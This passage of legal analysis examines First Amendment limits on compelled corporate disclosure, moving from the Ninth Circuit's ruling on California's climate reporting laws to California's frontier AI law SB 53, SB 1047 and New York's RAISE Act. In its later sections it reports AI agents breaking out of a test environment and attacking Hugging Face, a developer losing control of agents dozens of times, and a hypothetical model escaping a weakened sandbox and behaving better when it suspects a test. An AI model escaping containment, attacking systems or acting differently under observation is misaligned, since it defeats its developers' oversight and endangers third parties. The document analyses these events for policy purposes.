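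The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, so the challengers asked the Ninth Circuit to rule by November 3 on their request to block the laws during the appeal. They said the laws compelled companies "to speak the State's preferred views on climate change", according to the Climate Litigation Database's record of the filings, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The court would not promise a ruling by that date, and on November 10 the challengers applied to the U.S. Supreme Court. On November 18, without giving reasons, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal and left SB 253 in force. The challengers then withdrew their Supreme Court application.

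Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the appeal on January 9, 2026. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that they were more interested in compelled speech than in climate policy, and that they looked for a line between standardized data and the more judgment-driven narrative that SB 261 could require. According to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*, they also focused on whether the laws compelled speech at all. On that question, it would help a state to argue that its law regulates conduct.

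Such a defense did not help California, because the judges applied heightened scrutiny to every reporting duty in both laws, including the plain emissions figures. A state that limits carbon dioxide emissions could call an emissions report a by-product of regulating that conduct, as a restaurant's temperature log is a by-product of the rule that meat be kept cold. But neither SB 253 nor SB 261 limits what a company may emit, so the reports they require are not by-products of such a rule.

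A decision from eleven days earlier shows how narrowly the Ninth Circuit now reads this defense. California had barred employers from punishing workers for skipping meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions, and it argued that the law did not implicate the First Amendment. The state had a stronger argument than in the climate case, because firing someone is conduct. The judges, again including Bennett, still rejected it. The law "inevitably singles out employers based on their expressive activity", according to the court's summary of Judge Richard Tallman's opinion in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026). Singling out expressive activity is one of the two exceptions Chief Justice Burger recognized in *Arcara*.

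### Emissions from a company's own operations

Nguyen, writing for the majority in *Sanchez*, held that Scope 1 and 2 figures are commercial speech because they are factual, describe the company's own operations, and "bear on capital transactions", such as an investor's decision to buy shares. She wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may indicate lower returns, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

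The comparison with product warnings stretches the idea of a transaction. A warning in a phone shop reaches someone about to buy one, while an emissions report is available to anyone who might one day invest. SB 253 also covers private companies, whose shares the public can't buy. The challengers argued that the state should have limited the law to public companies, but the majority disagreed. A private company still borrows money, and its owners may sell it, so its emissions can matter to anyone deciding whether to do business with it.

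The majority also contrasted Scope 1 and 2 reporting with the laws that had received strict scrutiny in recent cases. AB 587 and the DPIA requirement both called for a company's own views on disputed subjects. A company reporting its Scope 1 and 2 emissions doesn't have to accept blame for them, treat them as a moral matter or endorse California's climate policy. The language about blame and morality echoes the 2015 decision on conflict minerals.

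The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted two of California's three stated interests as substantial: giving investors accurate emissions data that they would otherwise lack, and reducing emissions. It rejected the third, preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster, the state had argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible. The majority found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It added that a company doesn't necessarily mislead anyone by using green branding while lobbying against climate legislation.

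A mandated disclosure can therefore survive in the Ninth Circuit even if the state can't show that it corrects a deception. The majority didn't decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied, so it left open the dispute over *Zauderer* that is also before the court in xAI's case. But a state can lose that dispute and still have its law upheld, because a factual disclosure about a company's own business can pass the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

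California had unusually good evidence on emissions for a case about reporting duties. The majority credited studies that found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. The studies covered the same kind of figures that California was demanding, so the state did not have to rely on the general idea that companies behave better when they must publish what they do. Few states could produce similar evidence for a new kind of risk report, because researchers can't measure the effects of a duty that no government has yet imposed.

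The challengers also suggested that the state could estimate companies' emissions itself, but the majority rejected this alternative for Scope 1 and 2. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive means, and a company knows its own fuel use better than an official does.

California's interest in informing investors may be less secure than its interest in cutting emissions. The drug makers who have asked the Supreme Court to review Oregon's price law object to this sort of interest. If the Court agreed with them, California would have to defend Scope 1 and 2 reporting mainly with the studies on emissions.

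### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech and therefore applied strict scrutiny. The reports concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which the majority considered too far removed from the company's own operations and from investors' transactions. It reached this holding even though a Scope 3 figure, like a Scope 1 figure, is a number that a company can report without giving an opinion about climate policy.

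California probably failed that test on both of its remaining interests, even if they were compelling. It would be hard to inform investors accurately, because the pizza maker doesn't know how much methane its suppliers' cows produce. It can ask the farmers, who may not know either, or use industry averages and other proxies. The majority thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the report when the state could rely on voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. It also thought Scope 3 emissions affected a company's own risks too remotely to matter to investors. For its other interest, reducing emissions, the state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting leads to cuts.

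This holding is most convincing on the lack of evidence and weaker on the state's own estimates. If an industry average is too rough when the pizza maker uses it, it is just as rough when an official uses it. The majority could answer that a rough state estimate at least compels nobody to speak, which is a real advantage under strict scrutiny. But the same alternative had failed to defeat Scope 1 and 2 reporting, so the choice of test mattered a great deal.

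The claim about investors also depends on the company. Few people would sell shares in a pizza maker because of the electricity its customers' ovens use. But most of the emissions from an oil producer's product occur when customers burn it, and a carbon tax on fuel could permanently reduce the company's sales. An investor might reasonably care more about that company's Scope 3 figure than its Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures. California could perhaps defend a narrower law that covered only industries whose products cause most of their emissions, although it would still need to persuade a court that the figures are accurate enough.

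The line between a company's own operations and other people's conduct is also less clear than the three scopes suggest. Scope 2 emissions usually come from a power station that somebody else owns. The pizza maker calculates them by multiplying the electricity on its bill by an emissions rate for the supply, which is often an average. The majority still treated Scope 2 as part of the company's own operations. This makes sense if what matters is that the company bought and used the electricity and can prove it with a meter reading. On that view, a company's report can involve third parties as long as it starts with something the company did and can check in its own records.

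### Forecasts and value judgments

The majority held that SB 261 "compels noncommercial speech" because companies had to disclose, among other things, "subjective ideological assessments". According to Morrison Foerster, the majority gave two reasons for treating these reports differently from emissions figures. SB 261 required companies to predict uncertain future conditions, including possible legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. It also required them to judge how climate change should influence their business models and plans. In the majority's view, companies had to express value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed.

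The pizza maker would have to make three kinds of statement about methane. The first is a fact, its emissions last year, even if it has to calculate some of them. The second is a forecast of whether Congress will tax methane in the 2030s, and an honest answer might be that nobody knows. The third is a judgment about whether the company should prepare by selling fewer cheese pizzas, which may depend on how serious its directors think climate change is and how much they think a food company should do about it. The majority objected to having to make the forecasts and the strategic judgments.

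The court also blocked SB 261 as a whole, although some of the required content seems more factual. Companies had to describe what they were doing to reduce their climate risks, and a company that has moved a warehouse off a flood plain can report that without taking an ideological position. But a list of precautions makes little sense unless the company says what they are for, so a court could find it hard to separate the facts from the predictions. The Ninth Circuit had likewise declined to separate out any commercial parts of the DPIA.

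SB 261 then failed strict scrutiny for much the same reasons as the Scope 3 requirement. The state had not shown that the law would reduce emissions. It could have encouraged companies to disclose their risks voluntarily or, if it wanted lower emissions, regulated them directly.

The last of these alternatives, a limit on emissions, is odd because it would cost many companies far more than a report every two years. It is less restrictive only because it restricts no speech. States have often preferred disclosure because it is the milder form of regulation, but under the First Amendment it can count as the more restrictive one. Voluntary disclosure has a different weakness, since the companies with the worst risks have the least reason to disclose them. The majority's better point was that California had studies on what happens when companies must count their emissions but nothing comparable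 on what happens when they must write about the future.

### A divided panel and an unfinished case

Bennett, who had also sat on the panel that blocked the DPIA, concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part. A judge who concurs in the judgment accepts the result without necessarily accepting the reasons for it, so only Nguyen and Matsumoto clearly endorsed the majority's reasoning. That reasoning still binds later Ninth Circuit panels unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it.

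WilmerHale thought further review was likely because the panel had split. A petition for rehearing by a larger panel was generally due around November 23. The Dispute Index, updated that day, listed none from either side. The Supreme Court could also take the case.

The ruling came one day before companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 reports, and it left that deadline in place. Those duties could still be blocked, because the majority sent the case back to Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If he decides it can't, he will probably have to block the whole law, including the part that passed intermediate scrutiny. A legislature therefore risks losing a defensible reporting duty when it puts a doubtful one in the same statute, unless it makes clear that it wants to keep the defensible duty even if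 the other is struck down.

Wright also has not yet ruled on the merits. California could produce the evidence it lacked on Scope 3 and SB 261 at that stage, although better evidence would not change how the majority classified the speech.

### A risk report without harmful content

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 remark about "certain types of risks" gave states some hope that courts would apply an easier test to reports on dangers other than harmful content. *Sanchez* removes much of that hope. SB 261 did not require companies to sort or hide anything other people had written, but the court still applied strict scrutiny to the reporting duty, which probably failed it.

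The objection to compelled opinion can therefore defeat a risk-report requirement on its own, even when the opinions do not concern other people's speech. The opinions required by SB 261 were about crops, taxes, lawsuits and business plans.

In one respect, SB 261 was a better candidate for commercial speech than either of the earlier laws. It required companies to describe threats to their own finances, which interest investors, whereas a DPIA described harm to children who might never pay the company anything. California could argue that a bank lending to the pizza maker would care more about a report on future cheese prices than about last year's emissions total. The majority answered that usefulness to investors is not enough to make a report commercial speech if the company has to provide its own contested judgments.

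### Politics or prediction?

A state defending some other risk report has a good argument that the majority objected to politically contested judgments, not to risk assessment as such. The majority called the required assessments "ideological" and said that companies had to answer a "speculative and contested policy question". Americans have argued about climate policy for decades, so an opinion on how a business should respond to climate change can easily sound like taking a side, whereas few people would see a report on whether a dam might fail as political.

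American securities law supports this narrower reading. Public companies have long had to describe the main risks to their business in annual reports, and they routinely discuss possible lawsuits, new regulations and reputational damage. If every compelled forecast were noncommercial speech subject to strict scrutiny, much of that system would be in doubt, which the majority probably did not intend. A challenger could distinguish securities reports because they accompany an offer to sell shares to the public, while SB 261 applied to companies that sell none. But that distinction depends on the transaction, so it implies that a forecast can be commercial speech in some settings.

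The reply has two weaknesses. First, the majority's objection to prediction does not depend entirely on its objection to politics. A company can estimate its chance of being sued without taking a side on climate policy, yet the majority included litigation among the uncertain future conditions that set SB 261 apart from emissions figures. The majority also called the question both speculative and contested, and a later court could rely on either word.

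The Scope 3 holding is the more serious weakness. Companies only had to publish a number, not an ideological assessment, but the majority still applied strict scrutiny because the number concerned other people's conduct. To defend a reporting requirement, a state must therefore show not only that the report is free of political judgment, but also that it relates to the company's own operations and to a transaction in which the information matters. That could be difficult for any law, including one on frontier AI, that requires a company to assess what strangers might do with its product.

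Some reports on risk could still meet these two requirements. Suppose a state required the pizza maker to report how high its warehouses stand above the nearest river, how often they have flooded in the past 20 years, and what the company has spent on flood barriers. These are facts from its own records, and a lender would want them. If the state also required the company to estimate the chance of a flood in the next 20 years, that would be a forecast, but an engineer could make it with a published method. The reasoning on Scope 1 and 2 helps the state here because the buildings are the company's own, while the reasoning on SB 261 helps the challenger because the flood hasn't happened. *Sanchez* doesn't settle which reasoning should prevail. If the state went on to ask whether the company ought to leave the river valley because of climate change, the requirement would closely resemble SB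 261.

The narrower reading would also make the test depend partly on public opinion. A legislature can choose whether to require a measurement or a forecast, but it can't prevent the subject from becoming a political dispute after the law passes. A report on a technical danger might look uncontroversial when companies first have to write it and contested a few years later, once parties and candidates have taken sides. Companies that oppose the duty would then have a stronger First Amendment argument, even though the required questions hadn't changed.

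## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and risk reports

In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California collect figures that companies could measure, but blocked a duty to assess what might go wrong. California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), includes duties of both kinds. It requires developers to publish basic facts about each new model. The largest developers must also assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe and report what they find. Governor Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

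### Who has to report, and about what danger

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act as signed. The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. Most of the risk-reporting duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

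SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

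A developer can leave out risks from information that people could already find in much the same form outside an AI model. It can also leave out risks from lawful federal activity, and from harm involving its model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The risk covered by SB 53 is far narrower than the Design Code's "material detriment to children". A developer does not have to sort other people's posts or consider whether its model misinforms voters or distresses teenagers. A challenger could still raise a version of the censorship objection, because a developer that finds a weapons risk will probably train its model to refuse some questions. The exclusion for public information weakens that objection, since the act gives a developer no reason to withhold such information.

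### What developers have to write

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and considers both when deciding whether to release a model. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers needed to copy a model). The remaining topics are technical standards, internal governance and updates to the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

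A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

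Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

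- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

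These definitions leave out some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

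Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so a developer has much less reason to write what officials want to hear than a website had under the Design Code. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish release reports and report incidents.

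### The duties compared with the DPIA

| Duty | Who chooses the categories | Fact or judgment | Own product or third parties | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA under the Design Code | State lists eight factors but does not define harm | Mostly judgment | Own service, plus other people's content and conduct | Confidential, but the Attorney General can demand it |
| Safety framework | State lists ten topics; developer sets thresholds and methods | Description of company policy, based on judgments | Own models and procedures | Public, with redactions |
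| Release report: basic items | State | Fact | Own product | Public, with redactions |
| Release report: risk summaries | State defines catastrophic risk; developer chooses the tests | Both | Own model, including what users might do with it | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use summaries | State defines catastrophic risk; developer chooses the tests | Both | Own use of own model | Confidential |
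| Incident reports | State defines four kinds of incident | Mostly fact | Own model, sometimes after theft or misuse by an outsider | Confidential, but officials can share them within government |
| Ban on false statements | Developer chooses what to discuss | Covers both | Own models and risk management | Covers any audience |

SB 53 gives developers more control over the terms of their reports than AB 587 gave platforms, which had to fit their rules under headings such as racism and extremism. Developers must address dangerous capabilities, but they can define them in their own words and set the threshold themselves. That makes it harder to argue that the state has dictated their message.

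SB 53 is more demanding in another respect, because large AI developers must have an approach to each of the ten topics. The state is therefore making developers form views as well as disclose them. A platform with no policy on misinformation could report that it had none.

### Whether any of the duties regulates conduct

California's argument that SB 53 regulates conduct rather than speech is strongest for the framework requirement, because a large developer must follow its framework as well as write it. The developer can't follow a framework it hasn't written, so the speech and the conduct are harder to separate than under the Design Code, where a website could have obeyed every data rule without completing a DPIA.

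But the law schools in *FAIR* had to send emails because Congress had already decided what access recruiters should get. Under SB 53, the developer writes the rule it must follow. A cautious company could write that it will study the risks and use its best judgment, which would leave little to enforce. A challenger could argue that SB 53 orders developers to state opinions about safety and then act on them. The duty to publish is even harder to call incidental to regulating conduct, since a developer could follow a framework that only its staff and the state had read.

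The argument is stronger for some parts of the release report than for others. Like a restaurant's temperature log, an account of the steps a developer took to follow its framework shows whether the company did what it was supposed to do. A summary of the risks it found is harder to defend this way, because SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. California's climate reporting laws likewise set no limit on emissions, and the Ninth Circuit applied heightened scrutiny to every reporting duty in those laws. The internal-use summaries have the same problem.

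Incident reports under SB 53 resemble the reports employers file after a death at work. That resemblance would help California show that the reporting duty is reasonable, but it probably wouldn't exempt the reports from the First Amendment. SB 53 doesn't penalize the incidents themselves, so the duty to report them isn't a by-product of a rule against them. California would do better to accept that the reports are speech and argue that they are factual.

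The state's position could improve if it adopts separate safety rules. In September 2026, after a series of rogue-AI incidents, Newsom ordered agencies to develop some, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the standards limit how developers may test or release models, California could defend some of the reports as proof of compliance.

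The ban on false statements doesn't compel anyone to speak, so the DPIA ruling has little bearing on it. A state can forbid misleading commercial speech, but this ban also covers statements outside advertisements and mandated reports, such as a chief executive's testimony to legislators that the company's models could never cause mass casualties. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose all protection merely because it is false. SB 53 is easier to defend than that law because it bans only material falsehoods and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

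### Whether the reports are commercial speech

If the conduct defense fails, which First Amendment test applies depends mainly on whether the reports are commercial speech. The basic items in the release report very likely are, because a customer choosing a model needs to know which languages it supports and what its terms of use forbid. Judge Bernal treated the training-data summaries in xAI's case as commercial speech, and these items are closer to a product label than those summaries are.

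The risk summaries are less certain. Some test results help buyers directly. For example, a bank that plans to let a model work on its computers would want to know whether the model tends to use passwords it wasn't given. But a person using a chatbot to plan a holiday has little more reason than anyone else to care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would probably never have bought anything from the developer. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point about the DPIA, which required companies to discuss harms unconnected to any sale.

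The *Bolger* factors favor California more than they did in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A release report refers to a specific product, and the company publishes it when it launches that product. The legislature also found that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They presumably expected some commercial benefit, such as customers' trust, whereas NetChoice's members had no obvious business reason to tell the Attorney General how their services might hurt children. A challenger could reply that developers wrote those frameworks as much for regulators, critics and prospective employees as for customers.

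The law's purpose is a difficulty for the state. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. That suggests the reports are meant for policymakers, and a report to help officials write laws doesn't sound much like part of a transaction. The act's findings mention protecting consumers and promoting competition as well as alerting policymakers. In X's case, however, Judge Smith considered the intentions behind AB 587 irrelevant to the First Amendment analysis. If that is right, a court should look at what the report contains and who can use it. A published report on a model can be useful to buyers whatever the legislature hoped to learn from it.

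*Sanchez* gives California a second argument that SB 53's disclosures are commercial speech. The majority accepted emissions figures as commercial speech because they mattered to investors, even in private companies. A developer whose model caused a billion dollars of damage could face ruinous lawsuits, and that risk would matter to a prospective lender. But the financial risks in SB 261 also mattered to investors, and the court still treated those reports as noncommercial because of the judgments they required. The investor argument is therefore stronger for test results than for predictions.

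Neither route helps much with the internal-use summaries. They may concern a model that nobody can buy yet, and they are confidential, so neither customers nor investors can use them. Confidentiality may reduce the burden on the developer, but it also removes the usual reason for calling a disclosure commercial. Incident reports have the same problem, but they mostly contain facts, and the 2024 ruling suggested that a duty to give officials plain facts about a company's operations might face an easier test.

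The pending xAI decision could widen the category of disclosures that states may require. The Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief supporting California, argues that governments have long had authority to require factual disclosures about commercial products, particularly when they help consumers, researchers and policymakers. The risk summaries will be easier to defend if the Ninth Circuit accepts researchers and policymakers as a proper audience. If the court instead requires that disclosures inform purchasers, the summaries covering internal use will be vulnerable to challenge.

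The framework resembles a platform's terms of service, which the judges in X's case thought might be commercial speech. In both, a company describes in its own words how it handles its own product. The duty to justify material changes to the framework is more like Oregon's requirement that drug makers explain their price increases. The Ninth Circuit upheld that requirement, but this part of SB 53 would be harder to defend if the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

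### Misuse by outsiders and Scope 3 emissions

A challenger's most useful precedent on third parties is the *Sanchez* holding that Scope 3 emissions depend too much on other people's conduct. A developer could argue the same about weapons risk. Its model's answer to a question about a virus causes no deaths unless someone wants a weapon, gets the materials, carries out the work without being caught, and releases the result. The developer knows very little about who might do this, and it may never learn what a user did with an answer.

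California would reply that the model's capabilities are the developer's own product. Whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure does not depend on whether any user has asked it to. The developer can test this by giving the model the task and having experts grade the answer. The framework provision supports this reading because its thresholds concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer also has the model on its own computers, so it has better access to the evidence than a pizza maker trying to measure methane from its suppliers' cows.

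This reply is only partly right, as the oil producer from the Scope 3 debate shows. The carbon in a barrel of oil is a property of the product, and the producer can measure it before anyone buys the barrel, but the emissions fall under Scope 3 because they happen when customers burn the fuel. A maker can therefore know a product's dangerous property well, while the total harm depends on what other people do. A state would have a good case for making the producer disclose the carbon content of each barrel, and a weaker one for making it estimate its customers' future emissions.

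SB 53 covers both kinds of information. The result of a test of whether a model can help with a pathogen is like the carbon content. An assessment of whether the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths is more like the Scope 3 total, because the developer has to make assumptions about the number of malicious users, their skill and how well other safeguards work. California can defend the test result as a fact about the developer's product but needs a further argument for the assessment. It could point out that a developer has to report only on risks that are foreseeable and material, not on everything its customers might do.

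The comparison with Scope 3 fits only some of the risks that the act covers. When a model evades its developer's control during training, there may be no outsider involved, and a company that reports the event is describing its own operations. The case for requiring internal-use summaries is strong on this point for the same reason, but it is weakest on whether the speech is commercial.

SB 53 counts both running a model on the developer's own servers and letting people download its weights as deployment. A developer that runs the model itself can monitor how people use it and change its safeguards. Once people download the weights, the developer can't see what they do with them, and someone may retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. An assessment of the risk after that kind of release would depend more on what strangers do. The developer could still report what the original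 model did in its tests and what happened when its own staff tried to remove the safeguards.

### A measurement and a rating

Suppose a developer tests a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems, and deliberately weakens the sandbox for the test. The model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, and the developer rates the model's overall risk as low.

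The 3% is a measurement, and someone with the developer's logs could check it by recounting the scenarios. The developer's choices, such as which scenarios to run and how weak to make the sandbox, affected the figure. But a company calculating its emissions also chooses a method, and the Ninth Circuit still treated the Scope 1 and 2 figures as factual.

Nobody could check the rating in the same way. Two reviewers could both accept the 3% and still rate the risk differently because they disagree about how much a test can prove. The first might note that the developer's previous model used outside credentials or files in 40% of scenarios, and regard the new figure as good evidence that the risk is low. The second might note that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the previous one did. He might worry that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and call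 the risk uncertain.

If a large developer had to include this assessment in an SB 53 release report, California could argue that the developer need only report the 3% and describe the test, without giving its opinion of the risk. The act requires summaries of assessments and "the results of those assessments", but it does not require a developer to rate a risk as low or high. The legislature also found a need for "objective reporting".

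That reading has a weakness, because the assessment has to be of catastrophic risk. A reader can't tell from a sandbox percentage whether a model is likely to contribute to mass casualties, so a developer that gave only the figure might not have summarized such an assessment. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would have to decide how much explanation the word "results" requires before it could decide how much opinion the act compels.

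A threshold offers a partial solution. Suppose the developer's framework promised extra safeguards for any model that used outside credentials or files in more than 5% of scenarios. The developer made a judgment when it chose 5%, but when it reports that a model's 3% rate is below 5%, it only applies its own policy to a measurement. California could require that comparison without asking for an overall opinion. A threshold in words, such as whether a model would give a novice "significant" help with a weapon, works less well because the developer needs an expert's judgment each time it applies the policy, though still under a standard it wrote itself.

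A developer asked to rate the overall risk would have a stronger compelled-opinion argument than one asked only to report a measurement. After *Sanchez*, California should not assume that a rating gets less demanding scrutiny just because the risk comes from the company's own product. The state would answer that directors' views on how a food company should respond to climate change may depend on their politics, whereas a safety team rating a sandbox test gives a technical opinion. No court has yet decided whether that difference is enough to justify less demanding scrutiny.

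If a court objected to the ratings, it would not necessarily have to block the rest of SB 53. A clause in the law preserves every provision that can operate without the invalid one. The requirements to disclose the release date and intended uses and to report incidents don't depend on a risk rating, so they should survive even if a court strikes down the requirement to publish summaries.

### No First Amendment ruling yet

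As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 violates the First Amendment, and no developer appears to have sued on that ground. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold named SB 53 among the transparency laws that could face First Amendment scrutiny, but the case they discussed was xAI's challenge to AB 2013.

Some large developers may see little to gain from a lawsuit because they already publish much of what SB 53 requires. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. None of this makes the act constitutional, and a single developer could still challenge it, as xAI did with AB 2013.

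A developer could also challenge the law as a defense to enforcement. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied it. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. If he brought such a case, the developer could argue that the state had forced it to write its safety policy and was now punishing it for how it had described its own plans.

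The federal government has raised the compelled-speech objection in more general terms. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by requiring AI developers to disclose information. It also told the U.S. Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury sees the order as a sign that the federal government is more willing to contest state AI rules, including California's, although the example it highlights is algorithmic discrimination rather than safety reporting.

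The order does not determine whether any state law is unconstitutional, and the task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53. Because the speech rights at issue belong to the developers, the federal government would probably do better to support a developer's lawsuit or to argue that federal law overrides the state's.

A bipartisan draft bill in the House could displace much of SB 53 if it became law. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Developers could still make the same compelled-speech argument against the federal disclosures, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress.

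California's main court case over frontier AI safety so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still become relevant because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

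OpenAI's public reply did not mention free speech. A spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI would struggle to use the First Amendment against the main allegation, that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Such testing is conduct, and under *Arcara* a company can't avoid liability for conduct by pointing out that it also publishes research or runs a chatbot.

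A speech defense fits the complaint's other allegation better. The state says that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI could argue that some of those assurances were opinions or contributions to a public debate, which get more protection than advertising. But the DPIA ruling would not help OpenAI, because the state didn't order it to make those assurances. If the Unfair Competition Law already covers such statements, a developer would gain little by getting SB 53's ban on false statements struck down.

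The complaint also describes how hard it can be to get information after an incident. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it answered the state's subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. Subpoenas help only when officials already know there is something to investigate. Officials would get the quarterly summaries under SB 53 earlier, but those are also the reports California would find hardest to defend as commercial speech.

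## Duties to test, follow a safety protocol and be audited: SB 1047, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

California would have trouble defending SB 53's risk summaries as a regulation of conduct, because the law requires the developer to write them. That defense is much stronger when a state orders a developer to run tests, secure its model weights, follow a safety policy or allow an audit. The frontier AI laws that states have passed since 2024 rely on such duties less than SB 1047, the bill that preceded them, did.

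### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have regulated conduct more directly than any existing frontier AI law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

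The bill also required a yearly outside audit, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the first penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

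Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, including the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten framework topics (New York State Senate, 2026). It does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits the outside audit that earlier drafts had included.

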